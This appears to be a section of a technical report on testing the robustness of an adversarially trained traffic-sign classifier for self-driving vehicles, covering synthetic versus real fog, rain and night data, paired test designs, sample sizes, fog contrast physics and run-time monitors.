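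Adversarial training with a pixel budget also fills only part of the gap. A sticker changes a small area of a sign by far more than eight levels, so it lies outside the ℓ∞ budget, and adversarial accuracy at 8/255 doesn't show how the classifier handles it. The company would still need tests with physical alterations. It could also reduce its dependence on the classifier. The vehicle platform Hawkins describes has several parallel channels of information, and he suggests a system might use its GPS location to judge how likely a stop sign is. A vehicle that checks each sign against a map has some protection against stickers and fog, though the map can't help with a temporary sign at roadworks.

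## What tests would support the claim after adversarial training?

The company needs new results for every row of its argument. The cheapest way to get them is to add synthetic fog, noise and low contrast to clear photographs of signs. That works only if accuracy on synthetic weather predicts accuracy in real weather. The evidence that it does is good for snow and blur but poor for fog and night, and almost all of it comes from networks with standard training.

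### How well synthetic weather predicts real weather

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in an image as road, car, person and so on. They took many models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in normal weather, and tested them on Cityscapes test images with the benchmark's 15 corruptions added at severity 3. They also tested the models on driving scenes from *ACDC* (2021), recorded in real fog, rain and snow and at night. The table gives the correlation between the two sets of scores. The last column is the square of the correlation, which is the share of the variation in ACDC scores that the synthetic scores account for.

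| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

Agnihotri and colleagues concluded from the average that researchers don't need to collect images in bad weather to compare models, though they acknowledged that synthetic fog and brightness are weak substitutes. The average is the wrong number for a company worried about fog, since synthetic frost predicted real fog better than synthetic fog did. Some of the 0.759 correlation may also just reflect which models are better overall. A correlation concerns the ranking of models, so even a perfect one would not show how much accuracy a model loses on the road.

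Synthetic tests work better for blur. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a collection of 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs. The methods were larger models, self-attention, varied data augmentation and pre-training, so the result doesn't cover adversarial training.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) measured real losses by training five object detectors only on clear daytime scenes from BDD100K, a large driving dataset, and testing them on ACDC. Losses are percentages of each detector's clear-weather mean average precision, and the ranges cover the five detectors.

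| Condition | Images | Loss, average of four object types | Loss, pedestrians | Buses in the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 490 | 0–3% | 9–13% | 23 |
| Rain | 1,661 | 19–35% | 21–27% | 200 |
| Snow | 496 | 16–24% | 1–11% | 68 |
| Night | 487 | 50–63% | 35–49% | 57 |

Real fog barely affected detectors' average performance, whereas Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) found in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* that synthetic corruptions cut detectors to 30–60% of their original performance. The comparison is loose because the 30–60% figure covers many corruptions. The average loss in fog was small partly because detectors did better on buses in fog than in clear weather, which offset a loss of around 10% on pedestrians, but the bus result is based on only 23 buses.

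Night is the worst condition, and it shows a problem with the company's dusk row. Adversarial training helps with noise but hurts at low contrast, and images taken at dusk have both. The benchmark tests noise and low contrast separately, so a model could score well on noise and still read signs worse at dusk.

Synthetic fog can also be a poor substitute for real fog in training. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), detectors trained only on synthetic fog did marginally worse in real fog than a detector trained without fog. The quality of the simulation seems to matter. *SynFog* (2024) reports that image-defogging models trained on its more realistic fog transferred better to real photographs than models trained on two older synthetic sets.

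### Adversarially trained models in real weather

A search found no study that tested networks with ℓ2 or ℓ∞ adversarial training on images of real weather. The nearest evidence comes from CURE-TSR, the traffic-sign collection on which Robey tested training with models of natural variation. Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017, *CURE-TSR*) took the signs from Belgian video and a game engine, then added rain, snow and haze with visual-effects software, so the weather is synthetic even where the signs are real.

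*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) compares standard and PGD-trained sign classifiers at the three most severe levels of a given condition. Both kinds had also trained on level 2 images of that condition.

| Condition | Level 3, standard → adversarial | Level 4, standard → adversarial | Level 5, standard → adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haze | 55.2% → 83.8% | 54.0% → 63.1% | 47.5% → 53.4% |
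| Snow | 86.5% → 82.9% | 74.8% → 77.3% | 60.9% → 61.8% |
| Rain | 72.7% → 68.9% | 71.7% → 66.4% | 66.9% → 60.5% |
| Colour removed | 87.9% → 84.7% | 85.1% → 75.2% | 78.8% → 64.9% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy in simulated haze by 6 to 29 points but lowered accuracy in CIFAR-10-C's simulated fog by 17 points. One possible reason is that Temel and colleagues built their haze partly with a smoothing filter, whose effect resembles the blur that adversarially trained networks handle well. Training on mild haze may also have helped. The two simulations of similar weather produced opposite results, and nobody has checked which one is closer to fog on a real road.

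The loss in rain has some independent support. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained sign classifiers on clear images and copies perturbed within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but no rainy images. Over five training runs, average accuracy in the most severe rain was 54.0%, compared with 57.9% for standard training. Training on rain generated by a learned model of natural variation beat both, reaching up to 70.2%.

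*Adversarial Attack with Raindrops* (2023) is the closest to a physical test. Sign classifiers trained on images with simulated raindrops placed to cause errors also became harder to fool with physical drops. But the training used raindrops rather than small pixel changes, and the drops were an attack rather than ordinary rain.

### A paired test plan

The company will have to produce the missing evidence itself. It could copy the design of *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), which compared two drone detectors on the same images at ten fog intensities. The detectors differed only in their training data, and the scenes and labels stayed the same, so any difference in how they degraded had to come from the training. The company could test its sign classifier as follows.

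1. List every condition in the ODD and assign test images to it.
2. Before looking at any results, write down two limits for each condition and severity: the accuracy that the safety claim needs, and the largest acceptable loss compared with the standard network.
3. Keep all images of one physical sign, including any synthetic copies, out of the training set if any of them are in the test set. Otherwise the network may simply recognise the sign.
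4. Run the standard and retrained networks on exactly the same images, prepared in the same way. Apply synthetic corruptions in memory, because JPEG storage can hide a loss in light fog.
5. Report every condition and severity separately.
6. Paste cut-out signs onto matching and mismatched roads, as ImageNet-9 does with objects, and compare the drop in accuracy for the two networks. Add photographs of real signs in unusual places, such as a low temporary limit on a motorway.
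7. Accept the retrained network only if it meets both limits in every condition, after allowing for sampling error.

Both limits in step 2 are necessary. A retrained network can stay within the allowed drop in accuracy and still be too inaccurate if the old one was barely adequate. It can also meet the absolute limit after losing most of the old one's safety margin.

Reporting results separately for each condition also matters in real weather. The augmentation method in *Adaptive Sensitivity Analysis for Robust Augmentation against Natural Corruptions in Image Segmentation* (2024) outperformed competing methods on ACDC's fog, rain and snow images but not on its night images.

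Public datasets cover only part of the list. The table's weather and time labels for BDD100K come from *Robust Onion* (2026), and its fog levels for Foggy Cityscapes come from *Adversarial Defense Teacher for Cross-Domain Object Detection under Poor Visibility Conditions* (2024). Foggy Cityscapes is a version of Cityscapes with synthetic fog. GTSRB contains daytime photographs of German traffic signs.

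| Condition | Public images | What the company would have to record |
|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | GTSRB | Signs from its own country |
| Light fog | ACDC; Foggy Cityscapes at 600, 300 and 150 metres' visibility | Signs at known distances, with measured visibility |
| Overcast sky | BDD100K images labelled overcast | Signs at the lowest contrast the ODD allows |
| Dusk | BDD100K images labelled dawn or dusk | Signs at the camera's highest expected noise level |
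| Unfamiliar places | None found for signs | Temporary and relocated signs |
| Just outside the ODD | ACDC rain, snow and night | Fog slightly thicker than the limit |

BDD100K puts all traffic signs in one category, so it can test whether a system finds a sign but not whether it reads the number on it correctly. Recorded driving data also gives little control over conditions, as *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (2019) points out, and often lacks labels for their type and level. It makes sense to use synthetic weather to find where accuracy starts to fall and recorded weather to check the result.

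### How many images the comparison needs

Testing both networks on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because images that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the standard network gets right, $c$ the number that only the retrained one gets right, and $n$ the total. The loss and its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, are

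$$\text{loss} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{q}{n}}$$

where $q = (b+c)/n$ is the share of images on which exactly one network is right. The approximation holds when the loss is small. With $q$ at 10%, the numbers are as follows. The last column gives the margin of a 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors either side of the measured loss.

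| Test images | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 points | ±6.2 points |
| 490 (ACDC fog) | 1.4 points | ±2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1.0 point | ±2.0 points |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | ±0.6 points |

If the company instead tested the two networks on separate sets of 1,000 images, and each was 90% accurate, the standard error of the difference would be 1.3 points. The company would need 1.8 times as many images per network to match the paired test.

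Suppose the largest acceptable loss of accuracy in light fog is 2 percentage points. In a test on 1,000 foggy images, only the standard network is right on 65, and only the retrained network is right on 35. The measured loss is 3 points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 5. This is good evidence of some loss, but it doesn't establish whether the loss is more or less than 2 points. The company has not shown that the loss is less than 2, as it has to.

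A result of "no significant difference" isn't enough either, because a small test can easily produce it. If $q$ is 10%, the company needs about 6,200 images to show with 95% confidence that the loss is below 1 point, or about 1,500 to show that it is below 2 points. These sample sizes give an 80% chance of success if the networks are equal. ACDC's 490 fog images are too few to support either limit reliably.

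Requiring a network to pass tests on all twenty combinations of condition and severity makes a good network more likely to fail one by chance, which is another reason to collect more images. The extra tests don't make a bad network more likely to pass.

These calculations assume that the images are independent, and images of the same sign aren't. GTSRB has 30 images of each physical sign. If there are $m$ images per sign and their results have a correlation of $\rho$, the images are worth only

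$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 30 images per sign and a correlation of 0.5, a test set of 10,000 images is worth about 645, and the standard error rises from 0.3 points to 1.2. CURE-TSR has a similar problem. Its 3,334 test images per condition and level come from roughly 15 video sequences. The company should therefore count signs and journeys rather than frames.

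### Rare conditions and tests with no failures

Each condition needs enough images of its own, because more daylight images don't narrow the margin of error in fog. If one recorded sign in 200 appears in fog close to the ODD's limit, the company would have to record about 60,000 signs in ordinary driving to collect 300 such signs. It is better to seek out foggy places and then weight the results by how often such fog occurs in real driving.

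A small test with no failures can look better than it is. If a network's true error rate is $p$, the chance of no errors in $n$ independent images is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest error rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A classifier that makes no errors on 1,000 images could have a true error rate as high as 0.3%, or 3% if it was tested on only 100. To support a claim that it reads at least 99% of signs correctly in light fog, it would have to read 300 independent foggy signs without error, or about 470 with one error. Even if a detector had found all 23 buses in ACDC's fog, its true miss rate could still be one in eight.

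Adding synthetic fog to photos of signs produces more images but no new signs, so testing a model on a thousand versions of one sign reveals a lot about how it handles that sign but little about how it handles others.

### Why severity has to be finely graded

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell 24 percentage points between fog severities 4 and 5, so a company that needed 60% accuracy would know only that the network dropped below that level somewhere between the two.

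Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, tested how well robustness at one severity carries over to the next. They added noise to handwritten digits in ten equal steps, and used more than 20 methods to train networks on clean images and images from the mildest step. The small networks that did best at step 4 lost more than 10% of their accuracy on average at step 5. A 50-layer network with standard training fell from 97.4% at step 4 to 84.0% at step 5 and 54.8% at step 6. They saw similar behaviour on CIFAR-10 images that they darkened and made noisier to imitate low light. Digits are very different from traffic signs, but these results give no reason to assume that a network that passes at one fog level will also pass in slightly thicker fog.

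Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, made severity continuous. They used a diffusion model and trained small sets of additional weights that change its pictures towards heavy snow, rain, fog and other conditions. Scaling these weights by a number $s$ strengthens the change gradually while keeping most of the scene. For each image they recorded the failure point, the smallest scale at which the classifier $f$ gives an answer other than the correct class $c$:

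$$s_{\text{fail}} = \min\{s : f(X(s)) \neq c\}$$

The rankings of more than 40 classifiers changed with severity for some types of shift. When images were shifted towards a painting style, one transformer was the best at low severity but worse than the others at high severity. Errors accumulated gradually in snow, while a cartoon style made many classifiers fail at about the same point. Averaging over severities would hide both patterns.

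A 50-layer network stayed around 95% accurate on the generated weather up to a scale of 1.5. Its accuracy then fell, fastest in fog, but remained above its accuracy on real bad-weather photographs. Dünkel and colleagues think the real photographs are also harder for reasons other than weather, such as image quality, and they acknowledge that a generated image may change in ways unrelated to the weather. A failure point in generated fog is therefore a guide to where to test, but it has no unit that an ODD could use.

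Metres of visibility are such a unit, but they need a distance to go with them. In the standard physical model of fog, a camera sees a mixture of the scene $J$ and the fog's own brightness $A$:

$$I = J\,e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d}), \qquad V \approx \frac{3}{\beta}$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the object, $\beta$ is the density of the fog and $V$ is the visibility. The factor $e^{-\beta d}$ is the share of the sign's contrast that reaches the camera.

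| Distance to sign | Visibility 600 m | Visibility 300 m | Visibility 150 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 40 m | 82% | 67% | 45% |
| 80 m | 67% | 45% | 20% |

A sign 80 metres away in light fog keeps as much contrast as one 20 metres away in fog four times as dense. A test with nearby signs will therefore overstate the accuracy of a classifier that has to read signs at 80 metres in the same visibility. The company could grade severity by remaining contrast, in steps of a few percentage points, and then convert the contrast at which the classifier fails into a visibility limit for each distance.

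Real fog is patchier than the fog this formula produces, so the company should also check its synthetic levels against photographs. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, keeps its synthetic rain and snow between the 10th and 90th percentiles of selected statistics from real-weather images. According to the paper, this check doesn't show whether models would rank in the same order in real weather.

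### When a condition fails

If the retrained network fails in fog, the company can train it differently and repeat the whole plan, or keep it and limit the conditions it operates in. The simplest limit is a narrower ODD. If the network starts to fail when visibility drops to 250 metres, for example, the company could declare the system usable only at a visibility of 300 metres or more.

A vehicle with a narrower operational design domain (ODD) still has to detect when visibility drops below 300 metres, and fog can thicken within one bend of the road. It also has to stop or hand over control more often, and each stop or handover has its own risk. Narrowing the ODD works badly for low contrast, which is a property of the image and can occur in good weather. For instance, a sign may be faded or in shadow, and no sensible ODD could exclude every faded sign.

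A system that detects the condition at run time, then hands over control or stops, avoids some of these problems because it can react to the image itself. The classifier's own confidence, the obvious signal to use, is least reliable in the conditions that matter. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found calibration errors above 30% in the most severe rain for both standard and adversarially trained sign classifiers.

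A good calibration score can also mislead. In Mahin and colleagues' tests, the three detectors from the YOLO family had calibration errors below 3% in every condition, including night, when their average precision fell by more than half. Calibration error is measured only on the objects a detector reports, so a missed pedestrian or sign doesn't raise it.

Another signal is disagreement among several models. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) uses it to measure how reliable perception is in simulated and real driving, and reports that fog and low sun had the greatest impact. But models with the same weakness can agree on a wrong answer, so if the company trains all of them adversarially, they may all misread the same faint sign. An ensemble that includes a standard network, or a separate visibility sensor, would be less likely to share the classifier's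 weakness.

The monitor needs its own tests, on images just inside and just outside the boundary. The probability of an undetected misreading in fog is

$$P(\text{undetected misreading}) = P(\text{monitor misses the fog}) \times P(\text{misreading} \mid \text{monitor misses the fog})$$

The last factor may differ from the classifier's average error rate in fog. If a monitor misses 5% of dense fog images, the classifier misreads half of all signs in dense fog, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, then the classifier misreads a sign that the monitor failed to flag in 2.5% of dense fog images. If the classifier misreads 80% of the signs in the images that the monitor misses, the figure is 4%. Only testing the monitor and classifier together can show which figure is closer to the truth.

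Handing control to a driver also takes time. At 100 km/h, a vehicle covers about 280 metres in ten seconds. If a driver needs that long to take over, the monitor must detect the fog well before the classifier starts to fail. A vehicle without a driver would have to stop instead, and a car stopped in fog is hard for the next driver to see.
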